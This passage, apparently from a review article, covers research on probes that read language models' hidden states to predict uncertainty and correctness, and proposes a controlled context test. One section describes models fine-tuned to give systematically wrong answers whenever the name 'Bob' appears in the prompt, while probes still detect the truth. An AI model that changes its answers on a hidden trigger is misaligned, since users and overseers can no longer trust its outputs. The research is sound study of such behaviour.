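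Their probe uses Qwen's hidden state before the model answers to predict whether a family is sensitive. It is therefore a probe for unstable confidence rather than uncertainty itself, but the baselines would suit an uncertainty probe equally well.

| Predictor | AUROC on 135 families |
|---|---|
| Correctness probe on hidden states | 0.766 |
| Sensitivity probe on hidden states | 0.760 |
| Entropy of the model's next-token prediction | 0.727 |
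| Words in the prompt | 0.651 |
| Input embeddings | 0.567 |

The probe scores 0.11 higher than the classifier that weights the prompt's words by how distinctive they are, but only 0.033 higher than output entropy. Mishra and colleagues resampled the families 10,000 times and scored the probe and output entropy on each resample. The 95% interval for the difference between them ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so the data are compatible with either one being better.

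The probe's tie with output entropy means that access to the hidden states has not clearly added anything that the output probabilities don't provide more easily. The tie is not evidence that the probe reads the question, because output entropy depends on the model. Only the comparison with the word classifier tests for shortcuts based on the question, and the probe's margin of 0.11 over that classifier suggests that it uses more than vocabulary.

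Some of what it uses still seems to belong to the question. The probe's most confident mistakes were problems built on the same template as a sensitive one, but without an irrelevant number close to the answer. Mishra and colleagues conclude that it detects the type of problem well and the closeness of the numbers poorly. On fifteen families that they wrote after training, the probe's AUROC was 0.820. Five of these had an irrelevant quantity in the same units as the answer, and ten restated a relevant quantity in other units. The probe gave low estimates to most of the first kind and high estimates to most of the second, and within the two kinds its AUROC was only 0.667 and 0.688. (With so few families, neither figure is precise.)

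The labels depend only partly on the question. Of the 32 families that were sensitive for Llama, 25 were also sensitive for Qwen, compared with about 16 expected by chance. But 45 families were sensitive for Qwen alone, and if the question alone determined the labels, the same families should have been sensitive for both models.

### When a probe fails on new data

A probe that depends on the peculiarities of one dataset should do badly on another. Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The linear probe for Llama 2 7B fell from an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.51, and ReDeEP fell to 0.52. The best of the five methods, SAPLMA, reached 0.55.

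Srey and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. They sorted their seven datasets into short-answer, yes-no and multiple-choice questions. Probes scored lower on other datasets in the same group than on the one they were trained on, and lower still on datasets from a different group. Hidden states and attention patterns, which did best within a dataset, lost much of their lead on new ones. Scores dropped less for simpler signals, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens. Srey and colleagues suggest that the richer signals may encode biases specific to a task. A classifier with thousands of inputs does have more ways to pick up such biases than one with ten.

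This is what we would expect from probes that rely on spurious features, but it could have other causes, such as a change in what the label means. A summary that departs from its source and a wrong answer to a trivia question are both called hallucination, and there is no strong reason to expect one direction in the hidden states to detect both.

The format could also be responsible. The signal might lie along a different direction in the new format, so the old probe would miss it, although a uniform shift in the hidden states would leave AUROC unchanged. Srey and colleagues have evidence that format affects how well probes can read the signal. When they asked models to explain their answers in one sentence, the answers were no less accurate, but probes generally separated right from wrong less well than when the models answered directly.

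A method can also fail on new data because its settings suit only the original data. Dubanowska and colleagues tested ReDeEP with Llama 3 8B on Dolly, another dataset with supplied documents. The AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, with settings tuned for RAGTruth, and 0.62 with settings tuned for Dolly. There was therefore some signal to detect on Dolly, which the first result alone would not have shown.

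Some probes do transfer. Srey and colleagues trained probes on short benchmark questions and applied them to individual claims in long texts about 500 people, places, books and other subjects. The probes kept a useful signal, and in some settings they did about as well as probes trained on a limited number of labels from the long texts. Failed transfer is therefore a good reason to suspect a spurious feature, but identifying the feature requires a breakdown like the one for RAGTruth.

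### When the model takes the shortcut

Like probes, language models can rely on shortcuts. A model with no other information about a person might guess with high confidence from his Russian surname that he was born in Russia. A probe that then indicates low uncertainty is measuring the model's uncertainty correctly.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created this situation on purpose in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They made up 20,000 people, each with a birth city, a university, an employer and three other attributes, and trained small language models on texts about some of them. Each surname had an assigned value for an attribute. A person got that value with probability ρ, and otherwise got one drawn at random from all the possible values. The surname therefore gives no information about the attribute at ρ = 0 and fully determines it at ρ = 1.

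Suppose there are 100 cities, and a model has learned the surname rule perfectly but has no training data about a particular person. The entropy of its best prediction of that person's city is 4.61 nats at ρ = 0, 2.97 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.78 at ρ = 0.9. For a person whose city it has memorized, the entropy is close to zero at every ρ. The entropy gap that a detector has to find, between memorized and unseen people, therefore shrinks by more than four fifths as ρ rises from 0 to 0.9.

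Wang and colleagues tested several measures of output uncertainty, a score based on attention, and linear probes on hidden states. Some did well at ρ = 0, but all got worse as ρ increased, and most were no longer reasonably precise at ρ = 0.9. The same happened when they taught SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters, about the invented people. Teaching models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well at high ρ, and models with a billion parameters did no better than models with a tenth as many.

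At ρ = 0.9, if the unfamiliar people follow the same rule, a guess from the surname is right about 90% of the time. This high confidence is then an accurate forecast of whether the answer will be right, but it is no evidence that the model has learned anything about the person.

Nobody can set ρ for real models, so Wang and colleagues measured how often the subject of a question and the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Across four models, including GPT-5, confidence and consistency rose with this overlap. They ran detectors on two of the four, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 30B, and most did barely better than chance where the overlap was greatest. This evidence is weaker than the controlled experiment because questions with a large overlap probably differ from the others in many ways, but it makes it less likely that the effect is limited to small models and invented people.

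Confident errors of this kind could be useful in a context test. If a model always gives the same wrong city, adding a passage that names the right city raises its accuracy, while its semantic entropy stays low. The output of a correctness probe should therefore change, but the output of a semantic entropy probe should not.

### Recall and truth

Cheang and colleagues looked for such errors in ordinary models. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The answer "Chicago" is wrong, but it comes from a real association with Obama. When a model completes the same sentence about Brenda Johnston, an unknown person, with "Portland", it has no such association to draw on.

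To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They called an error associated if the prediction changed by more than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. They then trained detectors to separate correct answers from one kind of error at a time.

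| Detector (Llama 3 8B) | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. The large gap between the columns supports this, and Mistral shows the same gap, with 0.63 and 0.92 for the probe on the last token. Part of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers comes from the sorting, which picked out errors that depend on the subject as heavily as correct answers do. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, but point out that they found the same similarity when they disturbed the hidden states directly. The qualifier "mainly" is needed because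 an AUROC of 0.69 is well above guessing, so the probe picks up something that neither the answer's probability nor the subject's popularity provides.

A model can also have the facts and still get the answer wrong. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two candidate scientists, and separately tested them on the facts that should decide the choice. One Claude configuration got both facts right for 76% of the questions, but still chose the wrong scientist on 19% of those. These wrong choices made up 61% of all its errors. A probe that perfectly detected whether the model had the relevant facts would have missed most of this model's mistakes.

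### Whether popularity counts as a shortcut

Cheang and colleagues detected unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87 using the number of Wikipedia page views for the subject, compared with 0.93 for the best probe. Page views do not depend on the model being tested. It is unclear whether a probe that relies on popularity is using a shortcut or a legitimate sign of what the model has learned.

There is a good case for the second view, because models learn facts that appear often in text better than those that appear rarely. Popularity is therefore a cause of knowledge, not just a correlate of it. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) proposes a probe that predicts from the hidden state how often a fact occurred in the training data, and a system that searches for documents when the predicted frequency is low.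 Their example is the head coach of Forest Green Rovers, a little-known football club. They report no results for this probe, only for a system that used two existing uncertainty measures to decide when to search.

Dey and colleagues, however, count how often the fact occurs, not how often its subject does. On questions about the most popular subjects in Cheang and colleagues' data, Llama 3 8B was right 52% of the time, made associated errors 14% of the time, and made unassociated errors 34% of the time. Popularity does little to predict which of these outcomes a question will have, since a model may know a famous person's profession but not where her father was born. On the least popular subjects the model was right only 5% of the time, so popularity predicts errors well there, but a probe that relied on it would make the system search for the few obscure facts it already knew.

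Cheang and colleagues found that hidden states at the subject's name were about 5% smaller in the middle layers for unassociated errors than for correct answers. They link this to earlier findings that frequently seen names produce larger hidden states. A probe that used the size of these states would be measuring how familiar the name is to this particular model. A classifier couldn't get this information from page views alone, because familiarity would differ between models trained on different texts, but the information would still be about the name and not the answer.

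Popularity is therefore a fair sign that a model knows something about a subject, but it is a spurious feature for a probe that is supposed to detect whether the model knows the answer to a particular question. If someone taught a model a single new fact about an obscure person, the model could then answer a question about that fact, although neither the person's popularity nor the wording of the question would have changed.

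## What changing the model instead of the prompt shows

Teaching a model one new fact would reverse the context test by changing only the model's knowledge and keeping the prompt the same, word for word. Length, topic, format and popularity would be identical in both conditions, so none of them could by itself explain a difference in a probe's output. Unlike context addition, this design would also separate parametric knowledge from question difficulty, because a probe's output should change when the model learns the answer only if the probe measures parametric knowledge.

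Changing the model has its own problems, though. Two models can encode the same text differently, so the hidden state may shift along the probe's direction for reasons unrelated to the answer. If each model has its own probe, the probes may differ because their training labels did. The experiments closest to this design change far more than one fact, which makes both problems worse.

### Two models, one set of questions

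Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) reflects a model's own knowledge or just how hard a question is by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. One had trained on four copies of a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained each model to predict P(IK) on TriviaQA, using labels from its own answers.

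The two models, A and B, got many of the same questions right and wrong. A classifier that measured only how hard a question is could do well on those questions, so Kadavath and colleagues looked at the 650 test questions that only A got right and the 826 that only B got right.

| | A's average P(IK) | B's average P(IK) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only A got right | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Questions only B got right | 0.408 | 0.477 |

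P(IK) carries some information about the particular model. A's number is higher by 0.054 on the questions A got right, and B's is higher by 0.069 on the questions B got right. If P(IK) measured only difficulty, the two numbers in each row should be about the same, and if one classifier were just more confident than the other, its number would be higher in both rows.

But a gap of about 6 points is small. Suppose, to use invented figures, that A would answer 70% of the first set correctly and 30% of the second. A classifier that tracked A's accuracy perfectly would show a gap of 40 points, whereas A's actual gap was 5.5. Most of what determines P(IK) on these questions seems to be something both classifiers share, and difficulty is the obvious candidate.

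The gap may understate self-knowledge, because some of the disagreements are probably luck. If both models have an even chance of answering a question correctly, one will be right and the other wrong half the time, even though there is no difference in knowledge to detect. The gap may also overstate self-knowledge, because each classifier was trained on its own model's labels. If A were better at literature and B at sport, classifiers given only the text could learn this from the labels and produce the same kind of gap. The text could therefore still explain the gap when the prompt is fixed, because the classifier changes along with the model.

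### Swapping the labels

To address this problem, Kadavath and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they trained classifiers from both models on A's labels, and then on B's. If a model has private information about what it knows, it should have an advantage in learning its own labels, whereas the starting model should make no difference if only the labels matter.

The table gives the AUROC and, after the slash, the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. It reflects both ranking and calibration.

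| | A's labels | B's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from A | 0.8633 / 0.1491 | 0.8460 / 0.1582 |
| Starting from B | 0.8631 / 0.1497 | 0.8717 / 0.1443 |

B did better than A by 0.026 in AUROC on B's labels, and the two tied on A's labels. Kadavath and colleagues call the results mixed but encouraging, and found similar results when they used only the questions on which the models differed.

The asymmetry could arise because B is a better starting point whatever the labels. If this general advantage and a model's advantage in predicting its own answers add up, they would cancel out on A's labels and total 0.026 on B's, so each would be about 0.013. On this reading there is some self-knowledge, but it adds very little to the score.

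Results on newer models are mostly similar. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. When they did not see the answer, the two models predicted Qwen's correctness about equally well, and the same was true for Llama's. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) ran a similar comparison with probes. On factual questions, probes on a model's own hidden states did about as well as probes on another model's for two of the three models. On mathematical questions, probes on a model's own hidden states had no advantage.

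These comparisons used full test sets, which could hide a real advantage. On questions that two models both get right or both get wrong, predicting one model's correctness is the same as predicting the other's. If such questions make up 80% of the test set, the overall score would dilute even a perfect advantage on the remaining 20%.

Another test keeps the question and the weights fixed and compares several answers from the same model. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this with a model that runs its layers repeatedly. The probe reads hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the reply. For replies that had not yet stated an answer, it predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.641 for a classifier that used the words so far. The hidden states also held a signal about which of two answers to the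 same question was right. The question's difficulty can't explain that signal, because it is the same for both answers, but differences in wording still could. The scores are also uncertain because only 45 of the 412 replies were wrong.

### Making a model forget

A model that has been made to forget something is closer to the ideal comparison than a second model trained on different data, because most of its weights hardly change. Strong models answer many benchmarks almost perfectly, which leaves a probe few wrong answers to learn from. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) therefore create wrong answers by making the model forget.

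1. They take 11,679 easy science questions from a dataset called SciQ and run training in reverse. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the right answer more probable, and this procedure, gradient ascent, makes it less probable. They stop early so that the altered model stays close to the original.
2. They give the altered model 1,000 other easy questions and record its hidden states and whether each answer is right. Half the questions come from SciQ, and half are common-sense questions that the model was not made to forget.
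3. They train a linear probe on these hidden states and labels.
4. They apply the probe, unchanged, to the original model's hidden states on hard science questions.

The experiment included a baseline probe for comparison, trained on the original model's answers to the easy questions. Another version used dropout, which adds random noise to the model's attention layers instead of making the model forget. The tests covered three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 12B), two sets of hard questions, and probes that read the hidden state before or after the answer, making twelve settings in all.

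The probe from the unlearned model had a better Brier score than the baseline in ten settings, and the dropout probe did in eleven. The baseline was sometimes very poor. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, Llama got 24.7% right, but the baseline probe that read the state before the answer almost always gave a near-certain prediction of success. Its Brier score was 0.719, compared with 0.490 after unlearning and 0.267 with dropout. However, predicting a 24.7% chance of success for every question would have scored 0.186.

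Most of the improvement was in calibration. Unlearning raised AUROC in only four of the twelve settings, and the average over all twelve fell from 0.59 to 0.57. The probes learned to be less confident on hard questions, but they generally didn't learn to predict which of those questions the model would get wrong. A probe that tracked the model's knowledge of particular answers should have improved at both.

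The improvement also probably doesn't depend on forgetting. Dropout removes no particular knowledge, yet it helped slightly more often than forgetting did. Hager and colleagues also trained probes on ambiguous or unanswerable questions, which produce aleatoric uncertainty. This gave a better Brier score than the baseline in eight of the twelve settings, although they conclude that it is ineffective. Training a probe on wrong answers from any source may lower its confidence.

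The training data may also have introduced a spurious feature. After unlearning, the model's mistakes should be concentrated in the SciQ half, so a probe could learn to lower its confidence whenever it detects a science question. Since all the hard questions are on scientific or technical subjects, this would improve calibration and leave AUROC unchanged or worse, which is roughly what was observed. The results on ARC-Easy, which consists of school science questions, count against the simplest version of this explanation. The models got over 92% of them right, and the unlearned models' probes that read the state before the answer had a calibration error of at most 0.041, far lower than it would have been if they had lowered their confidence on every science question.

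These results show that a probe trained on a damaged model can be useful on the original. The main comparison uses easy questions for the damaged model and hard ones for the original, so the results don't show how one fixed probe responds when a model can no longer answer a particular question.

Even that test would depend on what unlearning removes. For *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), researchers trained a decoder at each layer of unlearned models to produce the supposedly forgotten answers from the hidden states. Across several unlearning methods and three benchmarks, they found that the methods mainly stopped the model from expressing the information and left it recoverable from the hidden states. A probe that stayed confident after unlearning could then be right about what the hidden states contain and wrong about whether the model will answer correctly. (How much the decoder recovers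 and how much it learns in its own training is a further question, the same one that leads researchers to keep uncertainty probes linear.)

### Moving a premise along a truth direction

Researchers can also edit the hidden states while the model is running, leaving both the weights and the text unchanged. The edit can be limited to a single direction. Schouten and colleagues did this with the truth probes they had tested on gibberish and unrelated premises. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B, they moved the hidden states at the end of a premise that the prompt labelled "correct" towards "false" along the probe's direction. They moved them by the distance between the average states for true and false statements, then measured how the probe's output changed for the hypothesis that followed.

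The output fell for hypotheses the premise supported and rose for hypotheses it contradicted. The largest change was a fall of about ten percentage points for supported hypotheses. Adding or removing a premise could not have shown this, because that also changes the text.

The effect's opposite signs for supported and contradicted hypotheses matter more than its size. The edit could reach the hypothesis only through the model's attention to the premise. If attention had just copied the shift forward, the output should have fallen for both kinds of hypothesis. The model must therefore have combined the premise's position along the direction with how the two sentences relate. Schouten and colleagues conclude that truth directions are among the things the model uses to take context into account. This seems right, but ten points is a modest effect, so the model may also do this in other ways.

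### Reflecting a hidden state

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether truth directions affect a model's answers. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In one task, the error was to accept sums whose first digit was one too high.

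Probes trained on Alice's prompts mostly tracked the truth on Bob's too, especially in the middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. In later layers, probes sometimes followed the model's output instead. Changing one name in the prompt can therefore change the model's answer even when a probe can still detect the right one, at least in models trained to behave this way.

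To find out which directions influence the answer, Mallen and colleagues reflected the hidden state:

h′ = h − 2[w·(h − μ)]w

Here w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and μ is the average hidden state in the probe's training data. A state that lies 3 units above the average along w ends up 3 units below it, and nothing changes in any other direction.

They measured the effect on Bob's prompts by comparing the model's output with the answers it had learned to give on those prompts. If the model relies on the direction, the reflection should reverse many of its answers and push the AUROC below 0.5. If the edit only breaks the model, the AUROC should be around 0.5, as it was in the early layers with every kind of probe. They suggest that the edit produced hidden states unlike any that occur naturally, which the remaining layers could not process properly.

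Directions computed as the difference between two averages (difference-in-means) affected the output much more than directions from logistic regression. Schouten and colleagues also found that logistic regression directions had the smaller effect. Most uncertainty probes use logistic regression, so their directions may predict errors well even if the model makes little use of them. But a weak effect doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, because the same information may also lie along other directions that the edit doesn't change. Even the difference-in-means directions had fairly small effects in the middle layers, where those probes transferred best.

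### Whether accuracy and confidence share the same parts

Both of those experiments were about truth. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, applied similar methods to P(IK), using eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe on the last layer, at the last token of the question, to predict the share of correct answers among 32 samples. They then disrupted the models in many places to see whether accuracy and the probe's output depended on the same parts.

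Their most precise method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on each question. The first run is normal. In the second, zeros replace the input vectors for the subject's name, so the model can't tell whom or what the question is about. The third is the same as the second, except that the researchers restore one hidden state from the normal run. If accuracy and confidence share components, each restoration should bring back the same proportion of both:

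(m_restored − m_corrupted) / (m_normal − m_corrupted) = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_normal − p_corrupted)

where m is the probability of the right answer's first token and p is the probe's output. Suppose m falls from 0.8 to 0 when the name is missing, and p falls from 0.9 to 0.1. If restoring one state brings p back to 0.5, which is halfway, it should bring m back to 0.4.

In most cases this prediction explained more than 60% of the variation in m across locations. Teplica and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe draws on the process that produces the answer, not on a separate calculation of uncertainty. Some overlap is expected, because the model computes its next token from the vector the probe reads. But the probe's output and the next token also depended on similar earlier locations, which a shared final vector doesn't guarantee.

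It is less clear what information the probe takes from those locations. Deleting a name removes both the model's access to the answer and any sign of how familiar the name is, and restoring it brings both back. A probe that measured only familiarity could therefore behave in much the same way. The probe's confidence and the probability of the right answer diverged when the question contained the answer. For "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the state for "Google" made the right answer less likely than when the whole name was missing, yet the probe's confidence rose. Teplica and colleagues suggest that the model may have a mechanism to avoid copying words from the question, but the result would also fit a probe that responds to familiar names.

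In their other main test, they replaced the output of one component at a time with zeros and compared the average change in accuracy with the average change in the probe's output. The median share of variation explained was 33%. In 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, the match was better than when they shuffled the layers at random. Because large models often compensate for the loss of one component, they also removed random sets of components. The effects on accuracy and confidence were related in all but one combination.

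The prediction in the single-component test ignores the direction of the change in the probe's output, so the result is weaker than it sounds. Severe damage sometimes made the probe more confident while accuracy fell, and this would count as a match. A stricter version uses the probe's output on the damaged model to predict that model's accuracy directly. This did better than chance in 27 of the 38 combinations, which is some evidence that a fixed probe can track a change in ability when the text stays the same. But removing an early or late layer can leave a model unable to write coherent language, which is very different from forgetting a fact.

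The tracing experiment also left out questions on which the normal model gave the right answer a probability of 5% or less, because there was almost no accuracy to restore. This excludes many confident errors, such as the model's wrong answer about which instrument the musician Terence Blanchard plays. Teplica and colleagues suggest that in such cases the probe may be following the path that leads to the model's preferred wrong answer.

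## How to design and read a context test

None of these ways of changing a model alters one fact and leaves everything else alone, so changing the prompt is still the more practical test. That test mostly needs better controls. The procedure below uses five versions of each prompt, and none of the experiments described so far ran all five on an uncertainty probe.

### Decisions to make before the test

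The researcher first identifies the probe's target, because it determines the reference uncertainty. For a semantic entropy probe, the researcher can sample ten answers to each prompt and record whether their semantic entropy is above the threshold used in the probe's training. For a correctness probe, the reference is the share of the ten answers that are wrong. Either reference lies between 0 and 1 when averaged over many questions, so it can be compared directly with the probe's average output. If the target is parametric knowledge, the reference in every condition is the model's error rate when given only the question.

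Recording both entropy and errors is useful whatever the target, because they can change by very different amounts. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) used o1-mini, an OpenAI model, to write passages of missing background knowledge for exam questions. In law, the passages lowered uncertainty by 38% to 58% but raised accuracy by only 4% to 5%. In physics, they lowered uncertainty by 14% to 34% and raised accuracy by 7% to 14%.

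The researcher then fixes the probe's weights, layer and token position, and writes down how large an effect will count as a pass. In their study of physics problems, Mishra and colleagues set their 0.5-nat threshold from a pilot of 30 families before training any probe. But they reported the best of 28 layers, and they acknowledge that their error margins don't account for that choice. In a context test, the researcher should choose the layer using only questions without passages.

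### Finding out what the model knows

The test needs questions the model fails and questions it already answers, none from the probe's training set. A large change in the probe's output after a true passage is a warning sign on questions the model already answers.

Entropy alone is a poor way to sort the questions. *KScope* gives the example of one model that splits its answers 45%, 45% and 10% among three options, and another that splits them 60%, 20% and 20%. Both have an entropy of about 0.95 nats, but only the second has a clear favourite. *KScope* therefore sorts questions by which answers the model favours.

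| Category | Answers the model favours |
|---|---|
| Consistent correct | One, and it is right |
| Conflicting correct | Several, including the right one |
| Absent | None |
| Conflicting wrong | Several, all wrong |
| Consistent wrong | One, and it is wrong |

The method draws 100 answers at temperature 1, spread over 20 paraphrases of the question so that the result doesn't depend on a single wording. It then applies four statistical tests in order.

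1. If significantly more than half the answers are invalid, for example because the model refuses, knowledge is absent.
2. If the valid answers don't differ significantly from an even split, knowledge is also absent.
3. Otherwise, the method looks for a set of options that are clearly more common than the rest, and narrows the choice to two.
4. If one of these two is significantly more common than the other, knowledge is consistent. If not, it is conflicting.

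Suppose the model picks three options 52, 44 and 4 times out of 100 answers. The gap between 52 and 44 could easily be chance, so its knowledge counts as conflicting. With counts of 75, 21 and 4, its knowledge counts as consistent. Ten answers are too few to tell these cases apart, because even an 8 to 2 split has a 5.5% chance of arising when the model favours neither answer, just above the usual 5% cutoff.

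A model can qualify as "consistent correct" while giving the right answer only 60% of the time, so the researcher should also require a low error rate, say 10% or less, for the group of questions that the model already answers. *KScope* has only been tested on questions with three options, so using it on open questions requires grouping the answers by meaning first.

The samples used to sort the questions shouldn't also be used to compute the reference uncertainty for the no-passage condition. If a model gets a question right half the time, it has a 5.5% chance of getting at most two right out of ten. The question would then look like one the model usually gets wrong, and would seem to improve when sampled again, even with no passage. Drawing fresh samples in every condition avoids this false improvement.

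### Five versions of each prompt

Take an invented question about the year in which a little-known botanist was born. The model sees the same question in five conditions.

| Condition | Text before the question | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | None | Baseline |
| Supporting | A short biography that includes "She was born in 1847 in a village near Ghent" | Giving the model the answer |
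| Answer removed | The same biography, but with "She grew up quite happily in a village near Ghent" | Keeping everything except the answer |
| Unrelated | A text of the same length about making glass | Measuring the effect of any added text |
| False | The same biography, but with 1862 as the year of birth | Separating consistent answers from correct ones |

The instructions, labels and position of the question should be the same throughout. Length should match in tokens as well as words, since two ten-word sentences can have different numbers of tokens.

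The comparison between the supporting and answer-removed passages matters most. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built PFaithBench, a benchmark of such pairs, by making small edits to passages that contained the answer. They tested whether 39 models would answer when given the supporting passage and decline when given the edited one. They did not test probes, but the pairs would suit a context test.

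Replacing one sentence doesn't always remove the answer. If the biography also mentions that the botanist turned thirty in 1877, the model can still work out the birth year. Joren, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to check for this kind of problem in *Sufficient Context* (2024). They call a passage sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is right, so the supporting and false passages should be sufficient and the answer-removed and unrelated ones should not. Their best checker, Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples. Simply searching the passage for the correct answer matched the labels on 81%. Because even the best checker made some errors, it is still worth reading a sample of the passages.

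The false answer has to be believable. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) takes it from another question about the same relation, so one birthplace replaces another. It rejects candidates that appear in the question or are another name for the right answer. It also samples the model's answers several times without any passage, which shows whether the model already tends to give the false answer.

FaithEval, a test set described in *HalluLens* (2025), has ready-made passages that lack the answer, contradict each other or state something false. But Zhang and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks usually use different questions for different kinds of passage. Differences in results between FaithEval's groups could therefore come from the questions as much as from the passages.

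### The measures

Write p for the probe's estimate of uncertainty on one question. The simplest measures average differences between two versions of the same question:

mean paired change = average of [p(with passage) − p(no passage)]

content effect = average of [p(answer removed) − p(supporting)]

mean absolute change = average of |p(unrelated) − p(no passage)|

The researcher should calculate the mean paired change separately for each kind of passage. The content effect is positive if the probe gives lower uncertainty when the answer is present. For unrelated text, averaging the absolute changes keeps rises and falls from cancelling out. The error scores of Schouten and colleagues also use absolute values, but they divide by an effect that may be close to zero, which this measure avoids.

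Another measure shows whether the probe changes most on the questions where the model does. Let x be the change in reference uncertainty on a question when the supporting passage appears, and y the change in the probe's output. The slope of the best-fitting line is

slope = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all questions. Suppose entropy changes by −1.6, −1.4, −0.2 and 0 nats on four questions, and the probe's output changes by −0.55, −0.50, −0.10 and −0.05. The slope is 0.32, so the probe's output falls by about 0.32 for every nat that entropy falls. A probe whose output fell by 0.30 on all four would have the same average change but a slope of zero.

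Sampling noise in the measured entropy changes makes the slope too small. If a quarter of their variation is noise, the slope will be about a quarter below its true value. A low slope is therefore good evidence against a probe only if the measured changes are reliable. The researcher can check this by splitting the samples in half and seeing whether both halves give similar changes. Drawing more answers per prompt reduces the noise.

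The last two measures to report are AUROC and calibration, calculated separately for each condition. If the conditions were pooled, a probe could score better just by detecting whether there is a passage. With supporting passages, few questions may still have high uncertainty, which makes AUROC imprecise, so it should be reported with its margin of error.

### Two probes with the same drop

The next table shows average outputs for two invented probes on questions the model fails without help. Both probes target semantic entropy, and the reference is the share of questions with high entropy. The last three rows show possible results for the reference.

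| | No passage | Supporting | Answer removed | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Probe B | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Reference if the model needs the sentence | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Reference if the rest of the passage is enough | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Reference if the model doesn't use the passage | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Both probes' scores drop by 0.45 when the supporting passage is added, so a test with only those two conditions can't distinguish them. If the model needs the sentence with the answer, probe A is close to the reference in all three conditions. Probe B gives 0.38 when the answer is removed, even though the model is still uncertain on 78% of questions, so it seems to respond to the biography rather than the answer.

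The verdict reverses if the passage is enough without the missing sentence. Probe B is then close to the reference throughout, and probe A gives far too much uncertainty when the sentence is missing. But probe B might be right by luck, because a probe that reacts to any added text would give the same three numbers. The unrelated passage about glass helps to check this. If the reference stays near 0.80 with that passage and probe B falls to 0.40 again, probe B is reacting to the presence of a passage.

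If the model doesn't use the passage, neither probe does well. Probe B's content effect of 0.03 is close to the reference's 0.01, but its output is much too low with both passages. Probe A's output is too low only when the answer is present. It may be detecting that the passage contains the answer, even though the model doesn't use it. The researcher therefore has to compare the probe with the reference in each condition, in addition to comparing their content effects.

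### Passages that help without the answer

The second of these situations could be common. Joren and colleagues found that leading models gave the right answer 35% to 62% of the time when the passage was insufficient. After the researchers removed the questions that models could answer with no passage, models still answered many of the rest correctly. An incomplete passage can narrow the possibilities, for example by placing the botanist in the right century, and a model may combine that clue with something it partly learned in training.

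Even a perfect probe would then have a smaller content effect. If 30% of questions have high entropy with the supporting passage and 55% with the answer removed, a perfect probe would show an effect of 0.25. A fair comparison measures other probes against 0.25, not against the full drop from the condition with no passage. Removing more clues from the passage can make the test stronger, but each further edit makes the two versions less alike.

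Telling a model to use only the passage doesn't solve this, because models often answer even when the passage lacks the answer. When PFaithBench's passages lacked the answer, Gemma 4 31B answered 23% of the time on average across four sets of questions. Qwen 3.6 27B answered 28% of the time normally and 57% of the time when it reasoned before answering. The model should therefore reason first in every condition or in none. The researcher also needs to count refusals separately, since ten refusals can look like ten consistent answers.

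### Questions with no room to change

If the model already gives the same answer to a question every time, semantic entropy is zero and a passage can't lower it. Including many such questions makes the average drop in output small, even for a good probe. They are more useful as a separate group, where a good probe's output should stay low with either a supporting or an unrelated passage.

Questions that the model consistently gets wrong can still help distinguish a correctness probe from a semantic entropy probe, as long as the passage changes the model's answer. *KScope* found that clearer, shorter summaries helped in the other four categories but not in the consistently wrong category. For those questions, naming the source and telling the model to trust it over its own memory helped more. A researcher who does this should add the same source and instruction to every passage.

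The sigmoid keeps a probe's output between 0 and 1, so the same shift along the probe's direction changes the output less near those limits. If the total that goes into the sigmoid falls from 4 to 3, the output falls only from 0.98 to 0.95, but if the total falls from 0.5 to −0.5, the output falls from 0.62 to 0.38. The researcher should therefore also report changes in the total before the sigmoid. Totals from different probes can have different scales, so Schouten and colleagues rescaled their probes to make the outputs without premises vary equally.

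### Copied answers

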